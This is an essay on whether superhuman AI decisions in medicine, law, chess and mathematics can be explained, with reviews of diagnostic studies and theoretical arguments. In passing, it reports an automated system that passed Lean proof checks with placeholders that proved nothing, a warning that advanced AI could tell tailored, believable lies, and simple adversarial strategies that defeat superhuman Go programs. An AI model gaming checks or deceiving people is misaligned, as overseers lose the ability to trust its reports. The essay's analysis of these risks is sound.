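# Opacity of superhuman decision-making and its consequences for trust and accountability in medicine and law

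## Decisions by machines that outperform experts

Some AI systems now make particular decisions more accurately than trained professionals, through processes that nobody can fully follow. This matters especially in medicine and law, because physicians and judges are accountable for their decisions, and that ordinarily includes being able to explain them. A system is opaque when the people concerned, whether patient and physician or litigant and judge, cannot find out or understand why it decided as it did.

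Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Doctors had treated the patient in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, and an OpenAI model later gave the correct diagnosis. The case came from a larger test in which the model and two attending physicians (fully qualified doctors who supervise others) read the records of 76 emergency patients. At triage, the first quick assessment on arrival, the model listed the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 51 patients, while the physicians did so for 42 and 38. When only the model or the physician it was compared with was right, it was more often the model. A doctor who disagrees with the model at triage therefore has a statistical reason to defer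 to it. The doctor can ask the model for its reasons, but cannot check whether those reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

### Terms

A system is superhuman at a task if it does that task better than the best human experts. A chess program can be superhuman even if it can do nothing except play chess. A superintelligent system, by contrast, would greatly exceed people in nearly all intellectual tasks. Companies do not always distinguish carefully between the two terms. For example, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents results on the diagnosis of written cases.

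People may not understand why a system made a decision because its owner keeps the workings secret, or because they lack the training to read what the owner discloses. A court can address both problems by ordering full disclosure and appointing an expert to read it. But if the system is a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text), the expert receives billions of numbers and the arithmetic that combines them, and still cannot explain in terms a physician would recognise why the model produced one diagnosis rather than another. The debate over superhuman systems is about this remaining complexity, and the system has outperformed the experts who would normally interpret a decision for everyone else.

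An explanation describes what produced a decision, while a justification gives reasons why the decision is right or lawful, however it was reached. A doctor may recognise appendicitis at a glance and afterwards write a note that cites the white-cell count. The note can be a good justification for the diagnosis but a false explanation of it, because the doctor did not use the count to reach it. An explanation is faithful when it matches the process that produced the decision. A fluent model can justify many decisions without anyone learning whether it has explained any of them faithfully.

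People can verify that a result is correct without understanding why it is. A biopsy can confirm a tumour that a scan-reading program flagged for unknown reasons, and software can check a machine-written proof before any mathematician has followed it. Similarly, people can rely on a system without trusting it. They rely on it, as they would on a thermometer, when they act on its output because they expect it to be right. Trust also involves believing that the other party is answerable or well disposed to them, so good test results that justify relying on a system are not enough to justify trusting it.

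Accountability is the duty of a person or body to explain and justify a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The duty falls on the physician, the hospital, the court or the manufacturer, because a model cannot face such consequences. A physician who followed a model's advice can cite the model's track record to justify the decision, but cannot explain why the model gave that advice. The strength of this justification depends on how good the track record is.

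### The Boston study

The emergency test comes from a paper published in *Science* in April 2026. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) evaluated OpenAI's o1 series, models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. It reports five experiments on written cases, mostly with a preview version of o1, and one on hospital records. The baselines include hundreds of physicians, most of whose scores come from earlier studies that used the same cases.

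The preview model's list of possible diagnoses contained the right one for 78.3% of 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its median score was 89% on five cases about what to do next for a patient. Physicians had scored 34% with the usual reference works and 41% with access to GPT-4, an older model. On six diagnostic cases never released to the public, the model's median score was 97% and the physicians' was 74%, but with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The model also did not do significantly better than physicians at including "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor has to rule out.

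Physicians have a ten-point scale, R-IDEA, for how well a written note sets out clinical reasoning. The preview model got full marks on 78 of 80 notes, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents (doctors still in specialist training). By the standard doctors apply to each other, the model's written reasoning is better than theirs. But because the scale grades the note as a justification, a note could earn all ten points even if it bore no relation to how the model reached its answer.

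In the emergency experiment, the full o1 model and two attending physicians in internal medicine each listed up to five diagnoses from the record as it stood at each of three moments. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess the source, one grader chose "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The shares of lists with the exact or a very close diagnosis were as follows.

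| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Evaluation by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was widest when the least information was available. The significant differences were all at the two earlier stages, and by the time patients were admitted, the model was only two cases ahead of the better physician. The grading was also fairly inconsistent, with the two graders giving the same score 54% of the time.

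The study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), made a bolder claim, reporting "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The *Science* version dropped "superhuman" from the title and added a caveat about the cannot-miss diagnoses and the six unreleased cases. The change was right because two internists at one hospital, though competent, are not the best diagnosticians alive, and outperforming them is not superhuman in the strict sense.

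### Microsoft's simulated panel

In the Boston test, someone else had already decided what to ask the patient and which tests to run, and much of the skill in diagnosis lies in those choices. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (*Science*, October 2026), introduced SDBench, a benchmark that leaves those choices to the system being tested. The system receives a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. It then asks questions or orders tests, turn by turn, and a "gatekeeper" program with access to the full case returns the results. If the real patient never had the test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. When the system commits to a diagnosis, a "judge" program scores it from 1 to 5 against the true one, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also adds up what the tests would have cost.

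The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play five doctors. DoNews' Chinese-language report *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes the roles. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses up to three tests per turn. A third looks for evidence against whatever the others favour, a fourth watches the costs, and a fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions. In an example from the paper, a patient had months of falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone pursued a nerve disorder through several tests and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with almost no fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and confirmed scurvy.

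MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. A cheaper configuration of the system scored 81% on the difficult cases.

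A reader can follow the panel's debate in the scurvy case, and it looks very much like an explanation, but the benchmark does not measure whether it is a faithful one.

### Objections to the comparisons

The physicians in Microsoft's comparison worked alone, and Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes them as general physicians. A generalist facing a case difficult enough to be published in a leading journal would normally consult a specialist. The 83-to-36 result therefore overstates the machine's advantage, and the 80-to-47 result on ordinary emergency cases is more informative.

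In the Boston study, the model and the doctors received only text. This put the doctors at a greater disadvantage, because at the bedside they also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient sounds. Written cases have also been tidied, which Brodeur and colleagues concede may make models look better than they would on messy data. This objection largely doesn't apply to their emergency experiment, which used unstructured text straight from the hospital's files. It still applies to SDBench, which uses published case reports and partly invented test results. Memorisation seems to be a smaller worry. The preview model scored 79.8% on journal cases from before the end of its training data and 73.5% on later ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

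The scoring is also open to doubt because it can reward long lists. The Boston graders used the Bond score, which runs from zero to five and gives full marks to any list that contains the exact diagnosis, regardless of how many wrong ones it includes. On the journal cases, the preview model's first suggestion was right only 52% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the whole list. However, the emergency experiment limited every list to five diagnoses, and on 101 of the journal cases the model beat a physician baseline on both its first suggestion and its first ten. MAI-DxO must give a final answer, so its results do not depend on long lists.

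*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. The researchers tested 21 models on 29 textbook cases, presented in stages. The models usually got the final diagnosis right, but at the earlier stage of listing possible diagnoses, they often failed more than 80% of the questions. The researchers conclude that language models settle on single answers too soon. To pass a question, a model had to choose every correct option and no incorrect one, so a list with one omission counted as a failure. Average accuracy across all questions was between 81% and 90%. The researchers left optional reasoning settings switched off. They also tested no physicians, so the study cannot show that doctors would do better under the same scoring rule.

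To calculate their summary score, Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy at five kinds of task on the spokes of a wheel, join the points, and divide the enclosed area by the largest possible area. For accuracies *a*₁ to *a*₅, the score is (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁)/5. If a model is equally accurate at all five, its score is the square of its accuracy, so 88% becomes about 0.78 and 80% becomes 0.64. Those are the scores of the best model, Grok 4, and the weakest, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Squaring therefore accounts for some of the wide separation that Rao and colleagues found between models.

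Anyone claiming superhuman performance has to specify the system and the task, because language models are less accurate than other programs at some diagnostic tasks. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* compared seven language models with Exomiser, an established program for diagnosing genetic diseases, on 5,213 published case reports. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, and the best language model did so in 23.6%.

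Emergency doctors mostly decide who needs care first, where a patient should go and what to do at once. The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a better list of diagnoses may change none of these decisions. Neither *Science* study measured whether patients fared better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO directly and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians, but it has given no start date.

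However, the published comparisons probably understate the systems that doctors can now use, because they tested older models. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and had replaced it well before the *Science* paper came out. The newer models that Rao and colleagues tested, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all placed in their top group, and the MAI-DxO work also used GPT-5, but even these models date from 2025.

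Law has no equivalent of the biopsy or later course of an illness that doctors can use to check a diagnosis, so the closest standard for a legal judgment is what other judges would have decided. Scores for the AI tools that some courts and arbitrators now use can therefore measure only agreement with human lawyers, and a system that disagreed with them because its judgment was better would score lower.

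## Arguments that a superhuman reasoner cannot be fully understood

Better tools may one day help experts understand more of what a language model's billions of numbers do, but some computer scientists and philosophers think that part of the difficulty is permanent. If they are right, a hospital or court that requires a full explanation of every decision will never get one from some systems, and will have to decide what to accept instead.

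### Yampolskiy's two claims

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues for this view in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He defines unexplainability as the "impossibility of providing an explanation for certain decisions" that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". He defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility of any human completely understanding a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions.

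Taken literally, the definitions of unexplainability and incomprehensibility describe the same situation, because if no accurate explanation is comprehensible, nobody can understand an accurate one. But Yampolskiy uses unexplainability for cases where the system cannot produce a good explanation, and incomprehensibility for cases where it produces an accurate one that its audience cannot understand. He accepts that people can understand a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems in new and unrestricted settings.

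His example of unexplainability is a neural network that approves or refuses loans based on a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and the network's weights (the learned numbers that determine how much each fact counts) would be accurate but useless. The lender could instead name the one or two facts that counted most, but the others also contributed, and the top one or two alone might have led to a different decision.

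A simple lending model might add up a hundred contributions and approve any applicant whose total is above zero. One applicant gains 3 points for income and 2 for repayment history, and loses 0.06 for each of the other 98 facts. The small deductions come to 5.88, so the total is −0.88 and the lender refuses the loan. An explanation that named only the two largest contributions would make the refusal look like a mistake. Another applicant loses 40 points for an unpaid debt, and everything else together could never add more than 30. The explanation "refused because of the debt" omits 99 facts but almost nothing that matters to the decision. Real neural networks also combine facts with one another, so their decisions can be much harder to explain than either of these.

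### The compression argument

Yampolskiy then offers a general proof. A decision follows entirely from the system's code and its input, so one very long whole number can encode everything behind it. A useful explanation has to be shorter than that number but keep all the information relevant to the decision. He treats this as lossless compression, which means shrinking a file without losing any information. No method can shrink every file, so he concludes that some decisions have no explanation that is both short and accurate.

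Simple counting proves the theorem about files. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 bits (zeros and ones). A description that saves at least 10 bits can be no more than 10 bits long, and only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 strings are that short. Since each description can stand for only one string, fewer than 1 in 512 of the original strings can be shortened that much. The same limit applies to strings of any length *n*, because there are 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1 short enough descriptions, and dividing by 2ⁿ gives slightly less than 1/512. Fewer than 1 in 500,000 strings can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

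However, the theorem concerns arbitrary strings, most of which are noise. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, and trained systems also have structure because they learn regularities in data. A table with an arbitrary yes or no for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts would take 2¹⁰⁰ bits, or about 10³⁰, while a network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits. The network's pattern of decisions is therefore an extreme exception among the possible patterns, and what is true of typical strings may not be true of it. People may still be unable to understand the network, since 32 million bits is four megabytes of numbers, and counting possible strings cannot establish whether a description short enough for a person exists.

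Yampolskiy advises against a system that makes only decisions it can explain, because it would sometimes have to pass over the best decision. This would be a serious drawback if the best decisions were usually incompressible, but the counting argument gives no reason to think they are.

### Later theorems

Two later papers prove theorems about AI systems instead of relying on the analogy with files. Both use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. In *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), Shrisha Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the system. An explanation with lower complexity than the system must give a different output for at least one input, because otherwise the two would be the same function and equally complex. The theorem doesn't establish whether the outputs differ for half of all patients or one in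 a billion. Rao also proves that an explanation covering only cases near the one in question can be much simpler than one covering the whole system. This is encouraging for medicine, where patients mostly want to know about their own diagnosis.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. They call an explanation completely faithful only if someone could use it to compute, to any precision, how likely the system is to give each output for each input. They also assume that an interpretable explanation must at least be short. Leaving out small terms, their result is:

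surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output

Surprise measures, in bits, how badly the system predicts the correct output. Complexity is the average length of the shortest program that gets from the input to that output. The inequality holds because the explanation, plus enough bits to make up for the surprise, would amount to such a program.

If the correct output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and a good model leaves 2,000 bits of surprise, a completely faithful explanation needs roughly 8,000 bits. That is about a thousand characters, or less than a page. The bound is low because an output's complexity can hardly exceed its length. A loan decision takes one bit and a choice among a thousand diagnoses takes about ten, so the bound rules out practically nothing for a single decision. It is more restrictive for long texts and images, or for many decisions taken together.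 Suzuki and Wang's advice is sensible even where the bound is weak. They advise developers to explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

### True but incomplete explanations

These arguments treat an explanation as a small copy of the system and count every difference between them as an error. But people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why the system reached one conclusion rather than another. A patient who asks why the diagnosis is appendicitis often means why it is appendicitis and not a stomach infection. A good answer identifies whatever in the record separates the two, even if the model also used many other details.

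A short statement can be completely accurate even if it leaves things out. "The bank would have approved this loan if the applicant had owed $5,000 less" is either true or false of the model, and the bank can check it by rerunning the model with the lower figure, although such post-hoc methods have other weaknesses. Yampolskiy uses "100% accurate" to mean both true and complete, but his argument applies only to completeness.

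A simplified explanation may leave out the part that matters. For example, a loan applicant who is told only about their debt does not learn that the model also counted a postcode that serves as a proxy for race. Whoever chooses which facts to mention can mislead the listener, and Yampolskiy warns that an advanced system could tailor believable lies to particular people. There is therefore a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, but researchers have to measure its severity for each system and each kind of question. Yampolskiy's conclusion that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable goes well beyond his definitions, which refer only to "certain decisions".

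### Long proofs and limited listeners

Yampolskiy's argument for incomprehensibility starts from the idea that an ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it was correct. For example, a chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. But some proofs are too long for anyone to follow. Similarly, a programmer could in principle convert any neural network into a huge tree of "if" statements, and people could read each line without understanding the whole.

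The forced checkmate is a justification of the sacrifice, and software could verify it even if the proof were too long for anyone to take in as a whole. A very long proof is incomprehensible only if nobody can divide it into results that people can study one at a time. Nobody holds a whole textbook in mind, but students can learn from one because its author has divided it up in this way.

Yampolskiy also cites Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, under which there are true statements that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove. He reasons that if decisions correspond to conjectures and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. This seems to be the weakest part of his case. Once a program has produced an output, the record of its steps is a finite proof that it produces that output, though the record may be far too long to read.

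His other argument is about the gap in ability between explainer and listener. Parents who tell a five-year-old where babies come from mention a seed and an egg, and leave out DNA. Yampolskiy expects the gap between a superintelligence and the smartest adult to be at least as large. He suggests that nobody could understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. He also contrasts the seven or so items in human short-term memory with the trillion a machine might hold.

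IQ scores, though, rank people against each other and do not measure how difficult ideas are. People also extend their memory with paper, notation and colleagues. A five-year-old who cannot understand DNA may well understand it at fifteen. A superhuman reasoner would be incomprehensible only if it had ideas that an adult could never grasp after any amount of study. A superintelligence may have such ideas, but the comparison with children does not show this, and it is less plausible for a system that is superhuman only at reading scans.

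*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) argues that a person can understand a move in a game only by breaking it down into steps small enough for a human mind, and that no such chain of steps exists if the strategy is "algorithmically irreducible". The paper's example is Move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. The conclusion depends on whether the strategy is in fact irreducible. The experts' reaction is evidence that they had not foreseen the move, but people often understand ideas that they could never have come up with.

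Yampolskiy (2019) treats prediction as a separate problem, arguing in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the premise that the system is smarter. This argument rules out perfect prediction at most. Deep Blue's developers did not know which moves the chess program would make, but they knew it would try to win. Similarly, a hospital could be unable to predict a diagnostic system's conclusion about the next patient but still have a good idea of how often the system will be right.

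### Essential and deep opacity

Before deep learning became widespread, philosophers were already writing about computations that nobody can follow. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He considers most computer simulations essentially opaque to humans because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. He uses the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

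Essential opacity in this sense is common and often harmless. Meteorologists rely on weather simulations even though they could never work through all the arithmetic. This opacity also depends on the method used to reach an answer. Humphreys accepts that it would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to a simulation's equations. Similarly, doctors may be able to confirm an opaque system's diagnosis by a method they understand.

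Humphreys also notes that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as relevant while another finds it too trivial to count, so opacity depends partly on what a person needs to know. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. This view is more useful to a hospital or court, which will rarely need to know every element of a process but may need to know a good deal about some of them.

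*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is shallow when an institution could find out the reasons for a decision but the affected person cannot, standard when even the experts do not know what the system does, and deep when experts could not possibly know what a system might do. The paper's examples of deep opacity are about privacy. If a hospital publishes anonymised records, no expert can guarantee that a future method, or a combination with other data, will never identify the patients. This could happen with very simple software, so deep opacity is not evidence that superhuman reasoning is too complex to understand.

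### Concepts that people lack

A model's reasoning might also be hard to follow because it uses concepts that people do not have. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "xeno-representations" for distinctions that a language model represents and uses but that no human concept adequately captures. It gives the hypothetical example of an internal feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person might describe all four as violated expectations, while the model tracks something more exact. A lawyer who asked such a model about the legal exception might get an answer in familiar terms that only approximated the distinction it had used.

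Pierucci and colleagues base their formal argument on counting. Any property of a network's internal state picks out a set of possible states. If there are infinitely many states, there are more such sets than finite descriptions. A real network has a finite number of states, *N*, and so 2ᴺ sets, which is 1,024 for ten states. For a realistic network, most of the sets would take far too long to describe. But they acknowledge that most of these sets are also meaningless. They say that only experiments can show whether trained models use distinctions outside human understanding, and the xeno-representations they describe are hypothetical.

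Pierucci and colleagues are more persuasive about why researchers might have missed such distinctions. Researchers usually start with a human concept, such as truthfulness, and look for it inside a model, so it is not surprising that they find human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for internal patterns that recur across contexts, affect behaviour when researchers alter them, and have no stable interpretation. Researchers could then locate and control a pattern without knowing what it means. Even so, failing to interpret a pattern would not prove that nobody ever could, because people can learn new concepts. Chess grandmasters, for example, have tried to learn some from the program AlphaZero.

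### The comparison with human experts

People cannot fully explain their own judgments either. Yampolskiy points out that most people cannot say how they recognise a face, and that in experiments, split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, made up reasons for what they had already done. He takes this as a sign that unexplainability affects all sufficiently complex intelligences. But if it affects doctors and judges, whom institutions hold accountable anyway, accountability must require less than a complete and accurate explanation. Müller describes the usual demand as justification "to an extent", with strict, codified standards for legal decisions and safety-critical work. Philosophers disagree about whether AI should have to meet higher standards than people.

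Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares opaque systems with specialists. A patient would need something like a medical education to follow a doctor's reasoning fully, but can reasonably defer to the doctor. Drawing on the philosopher John Hardwig, Ross says that deference makes sense when lay people have not done the reasoning themselves, cannot do it, and cannot assess the expert's evidence. Ross adapts these into three conditions for deferring to opaque AI: neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the required scale, no transparent model could practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available. Ross expects these conditions to rule out many of the most criticised uses of opaque AI.

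Patients can trust a doctor they do not understand partly because other doctors do, and those doctors set examinations, give second opinions and can take away a licence. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that society as a whole needs a community of people who can recognise when a proof is incomplete or when a formal version of a problem does not match the problem people meant to solve. If a system is better than every specialist, the specialists may not understand its decisions either.

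Ross recognises that opaque AI is harder to certify than human experts, and suggests building several models with different designs and training data and seeing whether they agree. The strength of this check depends on how independent the models' errors are. If three models are each wrong in one case in ten and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in only one case in a thousand. If they have learned the same mistakes from the same textbooks, all three could be wrong in close to one case in ten. Ross also notes that people trust professional bodies because of their long history, and suggests that for AI, training epochs (complete passes through the training data) might take the place of years. This is unconvincing because a track record consists of tests against new outcomes, and another pass through old data does not provide them.

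In medicine, biopsies and other outcomes can partly replace expert colleagues as a check on decisions, but an appeal court usually has to check a judge's decision by examining the reasons for it.

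## Chess and mathematics as tests of whether people can follow

In chess and mathematics, people can verify a machine's results without following its reasoning, because moves win or lose games and software can check proofs. Machines have beaten the best chess players for decades, and in 2026 they settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Both fields therefore show whether people can follow a machine's reasoning when there is little doubt that the machine is right.

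### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. They counted an idea as a concept only if another player could learn it and use it to solve new positions.

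AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the network produces a long internal list of numbers, *z*. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, *v*. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives *v*·*z*, which measures how strongly the concept is present. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with ones that its search had rejected, and solved this problem:

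minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … , subject to *v*·*z*(preferred) ≥ *v*·*z*(rejected) at every step

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong along the preferred line as along the rejected one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way. Minimising the total size of the weights leaves most of them at zero, which keeps the concept simple. (Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version needs some positive margin.)

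The researchers first tried the method on concepts that people had already named. Strengthening one of these concepts inside AlphaZero's network improved its results on puzzles about that concept, which suggests that the network uses such concepts when it chooses moves.

To find new concepts, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, then applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in the concept's positions, trained it on examples, and tested it on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested whether the concept was new. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About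 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and solved a new set. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
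|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop before retreating it to the square where a grandmaster would have put it immediately. The detour tempts Black to advance a pawn near the king, and a queen sacrifice several moves later works only because of that advance. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever", then solved two of four new puzzles on the same concept, having solved none of the first four. Another concept, valuing space above material, was harder to teach. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but not in a later one.

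The scores rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52, but the study had only four players, and one of them improved by a single puzzle. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers compared training on the concept's positions with training on random ones for the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not for the grandmasters, who might have improved after studying any of AlphaZero's games. They also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

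The grandmasters also saw only concepts that another program had already been able to learn, so their success does not show that people could learn the rest. The 97.6% figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people, because the method also found familiar ideas and ideas that applied to only one position. Still, the study is evidence against the strongest form of Yampolskiy's claim about incomprehensibility, because experts learned at least some new concepts from a superhuman system.

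A program that beats every human champion can still make mistakes that an amateur would notice. In 2022 and 2023, researchers showed that they could reliably defeat a superhuman Go program with a simple strategy of encircling its stones. In tests published in 2024, programs with defences against the known attacks still lost to new ones.

### A disproof that people could use

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. For example, nine points in a three-by-three grid give 12 such pairs. Paul Erdős conjectured an upper limit on this number in 1946. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements that exceed the limit. It used class field towers, a tool that mathematicians had developed for quite different problems in number theory.

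On the same day, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and rewrote it for other mathematicians. They had presumably seen the proof before the announcement, so the shared date does not show how quickly they understood it. According to *Automation Without Understanding*, they had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before the field could absorb it. One of the nine, Will Sawin, also published a paper that month with an explicit lower bound for the problem. His paper is better evidence of understanding than a successful check, because mathematicians can check each line of a proof without being able to do anything new with it.

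The disproof was harder to check with software than by hand. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. One team tried to translate the disproof into Lean with an automated system, but Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory. The system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the software's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation only by assuming the two deepest results it needed.

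### A proof that nobody had read

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its velocity becoming infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that such a flow can break down. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours.

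OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a 616,000-line version in Lean. Soon afterwards, Gamburd noted in the essay *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) that nobody had publicly said they had read the paper in full. It is unclear whether anyone has done so since. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof but were struggling with the text. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult" to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans".

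One OpenAI result is a set of points that exceeds Erdős's conjectured limit, and the other is a smooth flow that doesn't stay smooth. Both are counterexamples, so the type of result doesn't explain why people understood the first so much sooner. Part of the reason is that the second argument was longer and had no companion paper by people who had worked through it in advance.

The subject itself can be explained. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built similar breakdowns by hand for simpler equations. In August, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster extended that work with AI assistance, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas to another leading mathematician in a half-hour phone call. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November the two announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. Mathematicians may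 therefore come to understand why fluids can break down even if they never finish reading OpenAI's paper.

Gamburd distinguishes between a proof that nobody has read and one that nobody could read. Mathematicians often rely on results they have not checked, but they know anyone with the right training could work through the argument. Gamburd compares this to holding a promissory note, and thinks accepting an unreadable proof would be closer to religious faith. The 166 pages seem to belong to the first kind, since people can presumably read them with enough time.

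Anyone with a large enough computer can run a Lean proof through a second, independently written checker, so comparing trust in such a proof to religious faith goes too far. People do have to trust the checker, but they can test it on other proofs.

The length of a proof is a poor guide to whether people will understand it. Gamburd cites an example from the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, a machine proof that a single axiom is enough to define a group, one of the basic structures of algebra. The proof is only thirty lines long, but people cannot follow any two consecutive lines. By contrast, people understood the strategy of the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, even though a machine had to check nearly 2,000 cases.

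### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a particular function, which determine how closely the prime numbers follow a simple formula. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. He published the proof without an ordinary paper, as 175,187 files of Lean code totaling about 17 million lines.

Verification took about a day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes four checks at the University of Waterloo, all completed by 21 November without errors. The servers compiled every file and confirmed that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel then accepted every file again, and a second, independently written kernel checked the nearly 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems depend. Landymore (2026) reports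 in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared their "full confidence" in the proof.

Software can confirm that the theorem follows from the axioms, but people still have to read the theorem as written in Lean and decide whether it means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein therefore also published the formal statements with an explanation of why they have the intended meaning. Checking the statements is manageable because they are short, however long the proof is.

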